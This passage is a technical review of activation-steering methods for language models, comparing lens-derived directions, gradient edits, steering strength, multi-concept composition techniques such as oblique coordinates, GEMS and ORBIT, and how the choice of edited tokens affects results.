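These formulas work with any direction, and the logit lens and J-lens often give very different directions for the same word. Zahedi and colleagues compared them in Gemma 3 4B, using prompts with five solved examples followed by a question. If the question asks for the capital of France, two edits can change the answer from "Paris" to "Tokyo". One pushes the activation at the last token towards "Tokyo". The other swaps France for Japan at the "France" token, and the model then computes the capital from the swapped country.

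Their push adds a vector in proportion to the length of the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\hat d_w$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the added vector is as long as the activation. The table gives the first layer from which the pushed word became the top prediction for at least 90% of items. It also compares how often the model gave the new answer after a J-lens swap at strength 2, at the swap's best layer, with how often it did after copying the whole activation from a prompt about the new word.

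| Task | Logit-lens push | J-lens push | J-lens swap | Copying the activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Layer 7 | Layer 28 | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | Layer 6 | Layer 30 | 45% | 95% |
| Word to antonym | Layer 7 | Layer 22 | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | Layer 8 | Layer 27 | 1% | 88% |

The logit-lens direction can set what a token outputs starting at layers 6 to 8, while the J-lens direction does not do so reliably until layer 22 or later. For swaps on the two factual tasks, however, J-lens directions worked better, succeeding 73% and 45% of the time, compared with 2% and 16% for logit-lens directions at the same layers. They also worked better on the Dallas-type prompts from the previous section, where swapping the state gave the new capital in 92% of cases with J-lens directions and 38% with logit-lens directions.

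Zahedi and colleagues explain this by what the two directions represent. The logit-lens direction is the form in which the final layer reads the word. When they added it at the last token, the residual stream carried it to the output almost unchanged. Later layers usually turn the J-lens direction into the word, so it is better suited to computation still to come. The average cosine similarity between the two directions for the same word was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33, which fits the late success of the J-lens push.

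The size of an edit may also matter. The J-lens estimates the effect of very small changes, so its estimates may not hold for an edit as long as the activation itself. The J-lens swaps moved the activation by only 1 to 5% of its length. When they failed, the model kept its original answer, which is consistent with the edit being too weak rather than damaging the activation.

Neither direction worked for swaps in the antonym and translation tasks, but copying the whole activation usually did. The activation therefore contained the word in some form that the J-lens direction missed. At a country's own token, the J-lens ranked the country first or second from layer 1. Words from the antonym and translation tasks ranked only about 200th at their own token at layer 4, and those with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower. "Flat", for example, has 24 senses in the dictionary database WordNet,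 while "decorative" has one. Zahedi and colleagues attribute the lower ranks to averaging, since a name has similar effects in most texts, while the effects of "flat" depend on its sense in context. This model seems to select the sense around layer 16, which leaves few layers before the handoff, the point by which later tokens have already read the word.

Gurnee and colleagues likewise found that swaps in Claude worked best for concepts whose J-lens directions had a high cosine similarity with the unedited activation. This similarity was highest for countries and lowest for number words.

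### Deleting, adding and doing both

A swap removes one concept and adds another, so a successful swap doesn't show whether the removal or the addition caused the effect. To test the steps separately, Gong and colleagues used pairs of prompts with the same question about different unstated concepts, such as a black hole. In 2,400 trials on each of five models, they removed the original concept's component, added the new concept's direction, or did both. They added as much of the new concept as they measured in the activation for the other prompt. The table shows results for the J-lens version of their method, averaged over the five models.

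| Edit | New answer in top ten | Old answer still in top ten | New answer in, old answer out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete and add | 46.0% | 16.2% | 39.8% |
| Add only | 40.3% | 32.1% | 28.1% |
| Delete only | 4.5% | 36.0% | 1.3% |
| Random directions | 3.4% | 93.9% | 1.3% |

Deleting the old concept pushed the old answer out of the top ten in most trials, but the new answer appeared hardly more often than after random edits. A deletion can show that an answer depended on a concept, but it doesn't supply a particular replacement. Most of a swap's effect came from adding the new concept. This addition displaced the old answer slightly more often than deletion did, perhaps because a strong new concept outweighs the old one.

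The effect of the deletion varied between models. In Llama-3.3-70B, adding alone produced a clean replacement in 54.9% of trials, close to the 59.0% for the full swap. In Qwen3.6-27B, the rates were 6.8% for adding alone and 15.7% for the full swap. Reaching the top ten is also much easier than becoming the top answer, which Zahedi and colleagues required.

### Computing a direction for one activation

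Averaging over many texts makes the J-lens direction stable but may hide how a word works in a particular prompt. Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *iLens*, compute a new direction for every edit. For a word $w$, let $S_w(h)$ be the log-odds that the model outputs it next, and let $g$ be the gradient of $S_w$ at the current activation. For a small change $\Delta$,

$$S_w(h+\Delta) \approx S_w(h) + g\cdot\Delta$$

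The shortest change that brings the score to a target $S^*$ under this approximation lies along the gradient:

$$h' = h + \frac{S^* - S_w(h)}{\|g\|^2+\epsilon}\;g$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Replacing a concept takes two steps, the first meant to lower the old word's probability to 1% and the second to raise the new word's to 99%. Going from 1% to 99% raises the log-odds by about 9.2, so with a gradient of length 2 the activation moves 4.6 units. Each step changes the activation only along its gradient. Real scores are not linear, so a step this large may miss its target.

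They compute the gradient in a run with modified attention. From the edited layer onwards, the edited token can attend only to itself, and later tokens can attend only to it and to one another. Information from earlier tokens can therefore reach the output only through the edited activation. They then insert the edited activation into the ordinary model to see what it outputs.

Across four text tasks, the gradient edit outperformed the J-lens swap in all five language models tested. The score is the injected word's gain in top-ten appearances minus the old word's gain, halved and averaged over layers. In Qwen3.5-9B, the gradient edit scored 27.9 and the J-lens swap 4.7. Using the same gradient formula with the J-lens's own score instead of the isolated run gave 10.2, so both the formula and the isolation seem to help. In Gemma 3 12B, the gradient edit scored 6.2 and the J-lens swap 1.7.

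Averaging over all layers puts the J-lens swap at a disadvantage, since the swap works only between the layer where the lens can read a concept and the handoff. The gradient edit is also designed to make the model output a particular word, and the score measures whether that word becomes more likely. The edit could therefore score well by making the word more likely without changing the concept the model reasons with. When Texas is replaced with California, a more relevant test is whether the model names California's capital.

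### How strong an edit can be

The strength of an edit has no common scale. In a push, strength is a fraction of the activation's length, while in a rotation it is a cosine. Studies that use a difference of means usually multiply the whole difference vector by the strength. The length of that vector varies from concept to concept, so a strength of 1 may move the activation much further for one trait than for another.

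Ogasawara and colleagues deal with this by finding the range over which each trait responds steadily. They try many steering strengths on training questions and look for an interval, including zero, over which the score rises steeply from near its lowest value to near its highest. They rescale this interval to run from −1 to 1. For a trait labelled "power", the useful range before rescaling was roughly −0.6 to 0.5. Below −0.6 the effect levelled off, and above 0.5 the trait became weaker again, so adding the full difference between the averages overshot the best setting.

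Multiple-choice scores of this kind don't measure how steering affects longer text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models from three families as they summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They built difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, each from 100 pairs of texts, and added them at strengths from −5 to 5. The summaries' focus on a chosen topic grew steadily up to a strength of 2, then dropped at 5 as the text became incoherent.

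At steering strengths above about 2, the models began to invent facts that fitted the target. Summaries steered towards positive sentiment, for example, sometimes described good events that the source didn't mention. Readability vectors caused fewer inventions, presumably because a model can simplify its wording without changing the content. At still higher strengths, the summaries became repetitive strings of words associated with the concept. Larger models tolerated stronger steering before either problem appeared.

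Toxicity was harder to induce. In Llama 3 8B, it barely increased at strengths below 2, but summary quality fell sharply above 1. Braun and colleagues think that safety training limited the vector's effect until the edit pushed the model's activations far outside their normal range. The toxicity score rose at high strengths, but this is weak evidence of control because much of the output was repeated toxic words.

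High strength changes both the angle and the length of an activation. Aparin and Gaintseva tried to separate the two effects, using seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They found that the information about these concepts was in the activation's direction. Linear probes trained on activations scaled to length one did almost as well as probes trained on the originals, while probes trained only on the length stayed near chance.

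The length of the activations still affected the quality of the text. Rotating activations to a cosine of 0.7 with the concept while keeping their length fixed sharply raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Adding the concept until the activations reached the same cosine raised it much less. Multiplying the rotated activations by 1.2 lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the scores for the target concept by at most 2.5 percentage points. The researchers tried no factor larger than 1.2, so the best value may be higher.

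Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for information besides the steered concept. This can't be the whole explanation, because the next layer rescales the activation before its attention heads read it, so they receive nearly the same input whatever the length. But a longer activation is also larger relative to what later layers add to it. In the toy example, rotation shrinks the part at right angles to California from 5.51 to 4.25, and multiplying by 1.2 raises it to 5.10. Later additions may therefore be less likely to outweigh the rest of the activation.

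Keeping the length fixed wasn't a reliable safeguard at lower strengths either. When Aparin and Gaintseva added the same vector at every token and then restored each activation's original length, they got much the same results as with plain addition. They edited only one layer in each model, three quarters of the way through, so the best combination of angle and length may differ at other layers.

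Another way to limit damage is to edit only the activations that need it. Braun and colleagues skipped any token whose projection already exceeded the average for texts with the target property. This reduced the loss of quality but weakened control. Combining moderate steering with a prompt that asked for the same property gave a better trade-off between quality and control. In Gemma 3 12B, steering at a strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt changed sentiment about as much as steering at 1.5 without one.

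## Editing several concepts at once

To edit several concepts in the same activation, researchers usually add a weighted sum of their unit directions:

$$h' = h + \sum_k \alpha_k\,\hat v_k$$

Each weight changes the coefficient of one concept. But if a later layer reads concept $j$ with a dot product, its reading changes by

$$\Delta p_j = \alpha_j + \sum_{k\ne j}\alpha_k\,(\hat v_j\cdot\hat v_k)$$

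The second term is interference from the other edits. It disappears if the directions are at right angles to one another, and a researcher can then edit each concept as if it were the only one. (A sum also leaves open which person or object each concept belongs to, but that is a separate problem.)

### When concepts should be orthogonal

Park, Choe and Veitch worked out in 2024 when this interference should vanish. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and language are causally separable, for example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) restates their definition of a concept direction as one where adding any positive amount makes the concept more likely in the output and leaves the probabilities of all causally separable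 concepts unchanged.

The definition applies to the final activation, which the model multiplies by the unembedding matrix. Each concept $W$ then has two vectors. One, $\gamma_W$, is the difference between the unembedding rows of two words that differ only in that concept, such as "queen" minus "king". The other, $\lambda_W$, is the vector to add to the activation. For any causally separable concept $Z$, the definition requires

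$$\lambda_W\cdot\gamma_W > 0, \qquad \lambda_W\cdot\gamma_Z = 0$$

The two unembedding differences $\gamma_W$ and $\gamma_Z$ may still overlap under the ordinary dot product. Park and colleagues therefore replace it with a causal inner product, which corrects for how unembedding rows vary across the vocabulary. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the version based on their covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

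$$\langle\gamma_W,\gamma_Z\rangle_C = \gamma_W^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\gamma_Z$$

Causally separable concepts should be orthogonal under the causal inner product, and the vector to add for $W$ is $\lambda_W=\Sigma^{-1}\gamma_W$. For example, suppose each row has two uncorrelated entries with variances 4 and 1, and the two concepts have $\gamma_W=(2,1)$ and $\gamma_Z=(2,-1)$. Their ordinary cosine is 0.6, but their causal inner product is $4/4-1=0$. Adding $\gamma_W$ to the activation would raise the score difference for $W$ by 5 and the one for $Z$ by 3. Adding $\lambda_W=(0.5,1)$ instead raises the score difference for $W$ by 2 and leaves the one for $Z$ unchanged.

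The evidence that real concepts fit this scheme is weaker than it first appeared. Lee and colleagues point out that even random concepts are nearly orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a near-zero inner product between two separable concepts does little to confirm the scheme.

### Why extracted directions overlap

Most edits take place in the middle layers, where the unembedding matrix doesn't apply directly and there is no agreed replacement for $\Sigma$. Researchers usually compare directions there using the ordinary cosine. In Llama 2 7B Chat, Ogasawara and colleagues found a high cosine, 0.87, between the directions for seeking power and for coordinating with other AI systems. Texts about one of these traits may well involve the other.

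The extraction method can also make directions overlap. *GEMS* (Deng, 2026) built directions for empathy, accountability and minimalism by subtracting the average activation of the same neutral prompt from each concept's average activation. The cosines between these directions ranged from 0.74 to 0.87. Subtracting a shared vector would produce cosines of 0.5 even if all four averages were orthogonal and equal in length.

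Overlaps can also be negative. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) compared directions for conversational tone in Llama-3.2-3B. The directions for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45, so adding both partly cancels each, while those for "casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46. The unscaled vectors for a set of personality traits also differed in length, by a factor of up to 2.8 at layer 7. The longest vector dominates a sum of unscaled vectors, and the trait with the longest vector varied by layer.

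### Two directions with a cosine of 0.87

The power and coordination directions show how costly overlap can be. Suppose a researcher wants to raise coordination and lower power, and so adds one unit of $\hat u_1$ and subtracts one unit of $\hat u_2$. The projections change by

$$\Delta p_1 = 1-0.87=0.13,\qquad \Delta p_2 = 0.87-1=-0.13$$

The two edits almost cancel. To change the projections by 1 and −1, the weights have to satisfy

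$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.87\\0.87&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\alpha_1\\\alpha_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha_1\approx 7.7,\;\;\alpha_2\approx -7.7$$

Most of this still cancels, but the activation moves by 3.9 units in total. With orthogonal directions, the same two changes would move it only 1.4 units. The longer move also magnifies any other differences between the two directions, such as those caused by differences between the datasets they came from.

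Adding both traits with weights of 1 and 1 has the opposite problem, because each projection rises by 1.87, nearly twice the intended amount. Ogasawara and colleagues found that, with plain addition, the coordination score at full strength fell to about half of its peak when they also added power, and to about a fifth when they subtracted it.

Setting one projection after the other doesn't solve the problem either, because the last edit always reaches its target but moves the earlier projection away from its own. If both projections start at 0, setting the first to 1 raises the second to 0.87. Setting the second to −1 then requires subtracting 1.87 units of $\hat u_2$, which lowers the first to −0.63.

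### Oblique coordinates

Ogasawara and colleagues remove this dependence on order by setting coefficients instead of projections. With the trait directions as the columns of a matrix $U$, the method has three steps:

1. Find the coefficients $z=U^{\dagger}h$ that bring $Uz$ closest to the activation, and keep the remainder $r=h-Uz$.
2. Replace each coefficient with a target, based as before on the average activations with and without the trait.
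3. Rebuild the activation as $h'=r+Uz'$, where $z'$ contains the new coefficients.

The coefficients are oblique coordinates, measured along axes that aren't at right angles. The coefficient swap uses the same pseudoinverse, $U^{\dagger}$. Changing one coefficient doesn't change the others, so the traits can be set in any order.

That independence holds only for the coefficients. In the example, coefficients of 1 and −1 still give projections of 0.13 and −0.13, so the traits still interfere in any layer that reads them by dot product.

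The coordinates also make no difference to an edit that only adds. If $e_j$ is the vector with a 1 in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere, adding $c$ to coefficient $j$ gives

$$h' = r + U(z + c\,e_j) = h + c\,\hat u_j$$

This is plain addition, yet Ogasawara and colleagues report different results for plain addition and for an additive version of their method. They tested both on lowering sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, while raising warmth. The table shows how often the model preferred the answer that expressed each trait.

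| Edit | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Lower sycophancy only | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Raise warmth only | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, plain addition | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, additive version of the method | 51.5% | 42.0% |
| Both, setting coefficients | 51.5% | 43.0% |

By the algebra above, the change of coordinates can't explain the rise in warmth from 30.0 to 42.0%. The paper doesn't define the additive version separately. That version may have used a larger step for warmth, since rescaling the coordinates changes what a strength of 1 means. Or it may have differed from the published steps, because an appendix describes orthogonalisation as removing one vector's projection onto the other, which would produce a different edit. Either way, the result isn't good evidence that oblique coordinates help with addition.

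Setting the coefficients differs from plain addition, but it also left warmth well below the unsteered 61.5%. The data may partly explain this. Few of the training activations were warm without being sycophantic, even though the warmth texts were written to separate the two traits. The warmest answer was also longer than the coldest in 79.5% of cases, so the warmth direction may partly encode length.

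In a broader test, Ogasawara and colleagues measured how far they could move one trait while holding a second at −1 or +1. The table gives the difference between the moved trait's scores at its two extremes, averaged over pairs of strongly overlapping traits. The scales differ between rows, so numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Second trait | Plain addition | Setting projections in turn | Setting coefficients |
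|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, answer scores | −1 | 1.55 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Llama 2 7B, answer scores | +1 | 1.79 | 3.04 | 3.51 |
| Llama 2 7B, judged text | −1 | 1.95 | 0.09 | 2.24 |
| Llama 2 7B, judged text | +1 | 2.79 | 0.16 | 3.29 |
| Qwen3 8B, answer scores | −1 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 8B, answer scores | +1 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Most of the gain in Llama's answer scores came from setting the traits rather than from the new coordinates. When a language model judged the generated text, setting projections one after another hardly worked, and setting coefficients was only modestly better than plain addition. On Qwen3 8B, plain addition did better in one of the two conditions. The method makes combined edits more predictable, but its advantage depends on the model and how researchers measure the trait.

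### Keeping the added length under control

Adding several vectors at many layers can also make the activations far too long, a problem that Deng's method, GEMS, addresses. When Deng added the three directions at 12 consecutive layers of the 32-layer Qwen3.5-4B, the activations grew to 3.4 times their normal length and the text became meaningless.

GEMS edits only what attention adds to the residual stream. At each of the 12 layers and for each new token, it does the following:

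1. Take the attention output $o$ and scale it to length one, giving $\hat o$.
2. Subtract from the first concept direction its component along $\hat o$, and rescale the result to length one, giving $e_1$. Repeat for the other concepts, also removing the components along the directions already processed.
3. Replace the attention output with a mixture of the same length:

$$o' = \|o\|\Big(w_0\,\hat o+\sum_k w_k\,e_k\Big),\qquad w_0^2+\sum_k w_k^2=1$$

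The edit is strongest at layer 14 and fades towards both ends of the range. With Deng's weights of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04 for the three concepts, $w_0$ is about 0.99, so the attention output keeps nearly all of its original direction.

Step 2 makes the result depend on the order of the concepts, because it assigns everything two directions share to the first one. If the directions have a cosine of 0.87, removing the first from the second leaves a vector with a cosine of only 0.49 to the original second direction.

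Deng added the three unrelated directions and tested whether the model could still do arithmetic on 50 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions.

| Edit | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 46 (92%) |
| GEMS | 49 (98%) |
| GEMS without orthogonalisation | 46 (92%) |
| GEMS with equal strength at all 12 layers | 48 (96%) |
| GEMS applied to the whole layer's output | 2 (4%) |
| Plain addition | 2 (4%) |

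The difference between 46 and 49 is too small to suggest that the edit improved the model's arithmetic. The drop to 2 is clear, but orthogonalisation was not needed to avoid it, since the model did just as well as the unsteered one without orthogonalisation. Deng credits keeping the length fixed and editing only attention. Editing the whole layer's output failed even though it also kept the length fixed, which Deng attributes to damage to the facts that the MLPs retrieve. A simpler explanation is that a whole activation is usually much longer than one attention output, so the same weights produce a much larger edit.

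This is consistent with Aparin and Gaintseva's finding that text quality got worse when they kept the length of activations fixed. They edited whole activations at a single layer, so the extra length couldn't build up over repeated edits.

Orthogonalisation did affect the balance between concepts. Deng measured how far the edit moved the activations at layer 30 along three perpendicular axes, the first of which contains most of what the concepts share. Orthogonalisation roughly halved the movement along the first axis, from 1.34 to 0.70, and changed the other two much less, from 0.33 to 0.41 and from 0.45 to 0.42. When Deng left this step out, the dominant concept overwhelmed the others in the generated text.

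Deng also measured how closely the final activation aligned with each direction after plain addition. The cosine was about 0.65 when Deng added that direction alone, but only about 0.4 when adding all three. The drop more likely reflects the general breakdown of the model at that strength than interference between the directions, which is Deng's explanation. Three vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.8 add up to a vector that has a cosine of 0.93 with each of them, so overlap alone should keep the alignment high.

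### One rotation for all the concepts

ORBIT also preserves length, but rotates the activation once towards a combined target. For each trait, Ghasemi and colleagues start with two directions: the difference of means $\hat b_k$ and the strongest remaining direction of variation in the paired differences. They merge these pairs into one subspace and find a set of perpendicular axes for it, which form the columns of a matrix $E$. For each new token, the method then works as follows:

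1. Measure each trait's projection $s_k=h\cdot\hat b_k$. If it is positive, leave that trait alone. If it is negative, give the trait a weight of $g_k=-s_k$.
2. Add up the directions with these weights and scale the sum to length one, giving the target $t$.
3. Split the activation into the part inside the subspace, $EE^{\top}h$, and the rest. Point the inside part towards $t$ without changing its length, and add the rest back.

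$$h' = \|EE^{\top}h\|\;t + (h-EE^{\top}h)$$

If every trait already has a positive projection, the activation stays as it is. To lower a trait, the researcher reverses its direction.

Rotation can fall short when two directions are similar, as in the example with a cosine of 0.87. If coordination should rise and power should fall, and both are equally far from their desired values, the target is $\hat u_1-\hat u_2$ scaled to length one. Its projections onto the two directions are only 0.255 and −0.255. To reach 1 and −1, the activation must already have a length of 3.9 inside the subspace, the same length that was needed with addition. Ghasemi and colleagues offer an optional addition after the rotation for cases where this length is too small.

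The rule in step 1 can also backfire when traits conflict. If only coordination needs correcting at some token, the target is $\hat u_1$ alone, and rotating towards it raises power too. The method may correct this at the next token, where it measures both traits again.

Ghasemi and colleagues tested all combinations of up to three of five traits in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their main score is positive only if every trait in the combination improves, so a method can't score well by steering only one trait strongly. ORBIT scored higher than summing steering vectors, and its text was more coherent.

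Other methods learn how to combine concepts. *MSRS* (2025) trains a separate subspace for each attribute, orthogonal to the others. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) learns nearly orthogonal vectors and applies each only at tokens where it is relevant. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) replaces summed vectors with the gradients of a non-linear classifier trained on all the attributes. Ghasemi and colleagues point out that with these methods, adding or replacing an attribute requires new labelled data and retraining.

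### Combining subspaces with logic

A conceptor, the matrix that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues use in place of a single direction, can be combined with others by logical operations. If $R$ is the average of $hh^{\top}$ over activations from texts about a concept, its conceptor is

$$C = R\,(R+a^{-2}I)^{-1}$$

Along each principal direction, $C$ multiplies the activation by a number between 0 and 1, and a larger constant $a$ brings these numbers closer to 1. The operations are

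$$\neg C = I-C,\qquad C_A\wedge C_B=(C_A^{-1}+C_B^{-1}-I)^{-1},\qquad C_A\vee C_B=\neg(\neg C_A\wedge\neg C_B)$$

AND retains what two concepts have in common, which isn't the same as expressing both at once. Suppose two conceptors have the same principal directions. Where both keep 0.9 of the component along a direction, their AND keeps 0.82. Where one keeps 0.9 and the other 0.1, AND keeps 0.10 and OR keeps 0.90. A sentiment conceptor also doesn't favour positive over negative, since it is computed from texts of both kinds.

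Each operation's usefulness depends on how much the concepts overlap. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. Sentiment and political leaning scored about 0.19, sentiment and depression 0.34, and views on abortion and on LGBTQ rights about 0.50. NOT works well when overlap is low, since removing sentiment then preserves at least 80% of the political structure. AND keeps almost nothing when overlap is low, so they used abortion and LGBTQ rights for that operation. Across their tests of steering with one concept at a time, 13% of outputs were degenerate with conceptors, compared with 58% with additive methods.

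Restricting activations to a subspace can also improve ordinary sums of concept vectors. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing in Llama-2-7b. They found the 80 attention heads that most strongly copy the meaning of earlier words and summed the matrices that determine what these heads copy. Multiplying an activation by this sum emphasises meaning over spelling and other surface features. The word nearest to the computed vector was then correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for unmodified activations.

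The best subspace depended on the analogy. Heads that copy exact tokens worked better for spelling changes, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Keeping only the 256 strongest of 4,096 dimensions did not worsen the results, so the relevant information occupies a small part of the activation. The results suggest that irrelevant content causes many of the errors in concept sums. But Feucht and colleagues compared vectors without inserting them back into the model, so their results don't show that sums in these subspaces would make better edits.

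### Adding each concept at its own layer

In 2024, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots found that summing steering vectors for several behaviours was largely unsuccessful, while injecting each vector at a different layer was more promising. The vectors still overlap when injected at different layers, because the residual stream carries the first vector up to the layer where the second is added. But the layers in between can process the first vector before the second interferes.

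In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) returned to this idea with vectors for output language, refusal and conciseness in four Llama and Qwen models. The cosine similarity between each pair of vectors was close to zero at every depth, except that language and conciseness overlapped slightly in the positive direction in the later layers. Adding each vector at the layer where it worked best on its own steered language and refusal together reliably, but language and conciseness less consistently.

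Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors may need to be nearly orthogonal to be combined by addition. This would help explain the earlier failures if the safety-related behaviours in the 2024 study overlapped as much as power and coordination do. Their own results support this only weakly, because the cosines barely differ between pairs. They also didn't compare their method with summing the same vectors at one layer, so its success could be due to the choice of layers, the geometry or both.

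### Changes in other behaviours

Even a single edit can unintentionally change other behaviours, as when lowering sycophancy also reduced warmth. *SteeringControl* (2025) systematically tested for such side effects by applying five popular steering methods to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and measuring safety-relevant behaviours besides the target. The side effects depended on the combination of method, model and target, and were severe for some combinations. A method that is safe for one target behaviour may therefore need testing again for another.

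Steering one trait can affect another even when their directions overlap little. Ogasawara and colleagues measured how much the score for seeking wealth varied as they steered a second trait by plain addition. The standard deviation was 0.78 when the second trait was power, whose direction has a cosine of 0.73 with the wealth direction, and 0.57 when it was short-sightedness, whose cosine is only 0.03. Most of the interference from short-sightedness must have a cause other than overlap at the edited layer, such as the way later layers respond to large edits.

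Orthogonal directions can produce the same behaviour. The 2024 LessWrong post *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* describes hundreds of mutually orthogonal vectors that each made a model write code. Later layers could cause this by turning different inputs into similar activations. A cosine of zero shows that two directions don't overlap at one layer, but a researcher has to steer with each and compare the outputs to find out whether they function as separate concepts in the model.

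## Choosing which tokens to edit

The formulas for adding, removing and swapping concepts each change one activation, so a researcher also has to decide which tokens to apply them to. To replace Texas with California, the researcher has to edit the activation at "Dallas", in a layer before attention copies the information about Texas to later tokens. A trait such as politeness has no single location, so researchers usually steer it by editing many tokens. They may edit all the prompt tokens, only the last prompt token, every token the model generates, or the whole text. The same direction at the same strength can have very different effects depending on which tokens are edited.

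### How an edit reaches later tokens

An edit can reach the output directly, through the edited token's own column, or through attention from later tokens. In an attention head, a token's key determines how much attention it receives, and its value determines what it passes on. If $q$ is the query of the token that is reading, the head's output is

$$o(q)=\frac{\sum_j a_j(q)\,v_j}{\sum_j a_j(q)},\qquad a_j(q)=\exp\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

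Here $k_j=W_K h_j$ is the key of token $j$, $v_j=W_V h_j$ is its value, and $d_k$ is the dimension of a key. Adding a vector $r$ to the activation $h_j$ adds $W_K r$ to the key and $W_V r$ to the value. If token $j$ receives 2% of a head's attention and the edit changes only its value, the head's output changes by 2% of $W_V r$. If the edit also changes the key, the token's share of attention may rise or fall.

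An edit early in the text may have almost no effect if later tokens barely attend to it, while the effects of small edits at many tokens can add up.

| Tokens edited | Route to the first output token | Route to later output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | Direct | Attention to one edited token |
| All prompt tokens | Direct, plus attention to the rest of the prompt | Attention to the edited prompt |
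| All generated tokens | None | Direct, plus attention to earlier output |
| Whole text | Direct, plus attention to the rest of the prompt | Direct, plus attention to everything earlier |

Editing activations only at generated tokens can't change the first output token, because the model predicts it at the last token of the prompt. For this reason, many studies that steer throughout generation start at the last prompt token or edit activations at other prompt tokens as well.

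Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, worked out how much stronger an edit at one token must be to replace a weaker edit at many. If the weaker edit has strength $\lambda$ at a set of tokens $S$, the matching strength at a single token $j$ in that set is

$$\beta^* = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S}a_i(q)}{a_j(q)}$$

Suppose a researcher steers 100 tokens at a strength of 0.1, and the last prompt token receives 5% of the attention that a head gives to those 100. Steering that token alone at a strength of 2 should have about the same effect on the head's output. The match is exact if the edit leaves attention weights unchanged. In OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared single-token edits of various strengths with an edit of strength 0.1 at 128 positions. The predicted strength came closest to reproducing the attention output of the 128-position edit.

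A steering strength therefore means little unless we know which tokens were edited. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, edit every prompt token in their main experiments and use a different range of strengths for each steering configuration. To measure how easily a concept can be steered, they divide the rate at which the success rate rises with strength by the length of the vector. An edit at one token would tend to score lower than the same edit at every prompt token, even with an equally good vector.

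### Replacing a prompt token with an edit

A prompt also influences later text through attention. When a user appends an instruction, the activations at earlier tokens stay the same, but later tokens can also attend to the instruction's keys and values. Zhu and Zhu asked whether editing an existing token could have the same effect on an attention head as adding a prompt token.

Let the last token of the original text have weight $a_n$ and value $v_n$, and let the added prompt token have weight $a_p$ and value $v_p$. To replace both, the edited token needs a weight and value of

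$$a_n' = a_n+a_p,\qquad v_n'=\frac{a_n v_n+a_p v_p}{a_n+a_p}$$

As an example, suppose each value is a single number. The earlier tokens have a total weight of 4 and an average value of 1, the last token has weight 1 and value 2, and the prompt token has weight 3 and value 6. The head's output is $(4+2+18)/8=3$ with the prompt token and $(4+2)/5=1.2$ without it. Changing the last token's weight to 4 and its value to 5 also gives $(4+20)/8=3$ without the prompt token.

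The vector that achieves this has two parts:

$$r=\frac{a_p}{a_n+a_p}\,(h_p-h_n)+c\,z$$

The first part moves the activation some of the way towards that of the prompt token, three quarters of the way in the example, which gives the right value. The second part uses a direction $z$ that the value matrix maps to zero ($W_V z=0$) but that changes how well the key matches the query. The researcher chooses $c$ to give the right weight. The theorem requires only that such a direction exists, which is a mild condition. A head's values usually have far fewer dimensions than the activations, so $W_V$ maps many directions to zero.

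The other assumptions are much stronger. The theorem covers one head in one layer and keeps the query and all other activations fixed. In a full model, an edit changes the activations in later layers, including their queries. The proof also leaves out rescaling and the encoding of token positions. A layer has many heads that all read the same edited activation, and there may be no single vector that works for all of them.

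Even within one head, each later token has its own query. The same edit still matches the prompt token exactly if the change in query is orthogonal to both $k_p-k_n$ and $W_K r$. The first vector is the difference between the two tokens' keys, which determines their relative weights. The second determines how much the edit multiplies the edited token's weight. For other queries, the error grows at most in proportion to how far the query has moved along these two vectors.

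With more tokens, the match is harder to preserve. Every token has its own key, so a change in the query can shift attention among the prompt tokens or among the edited ones. Adding the same $r$ at every edited token multiplies all their weights by the same factor, which can't correct for these shifts. With $m$ prompt tokens and $k$ edited tokens, changing the query can spoil the match along up to $m+k$ directions. In tests on OLMo 3 7B that included rescaling and position encoding, the error grew as queries moved along these directions and tended to be larger with more prompt tokens or more edited tokens. Editing more tokens therefore doesn't necessarily make steering more like prompting.

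The matching vector also depends on the prompt, the text and the query, but researchers want one vector they can reuse. Zhu and Zhu solved for a vector across all heads and found that its cosine similarity with a difference-of-means vector for safety was positive at every layer they tested. They call this partial alignment, so the theorem is better seen as motivation for the experiments that follow than as an explanation of their results.

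### Steering only the start of a response

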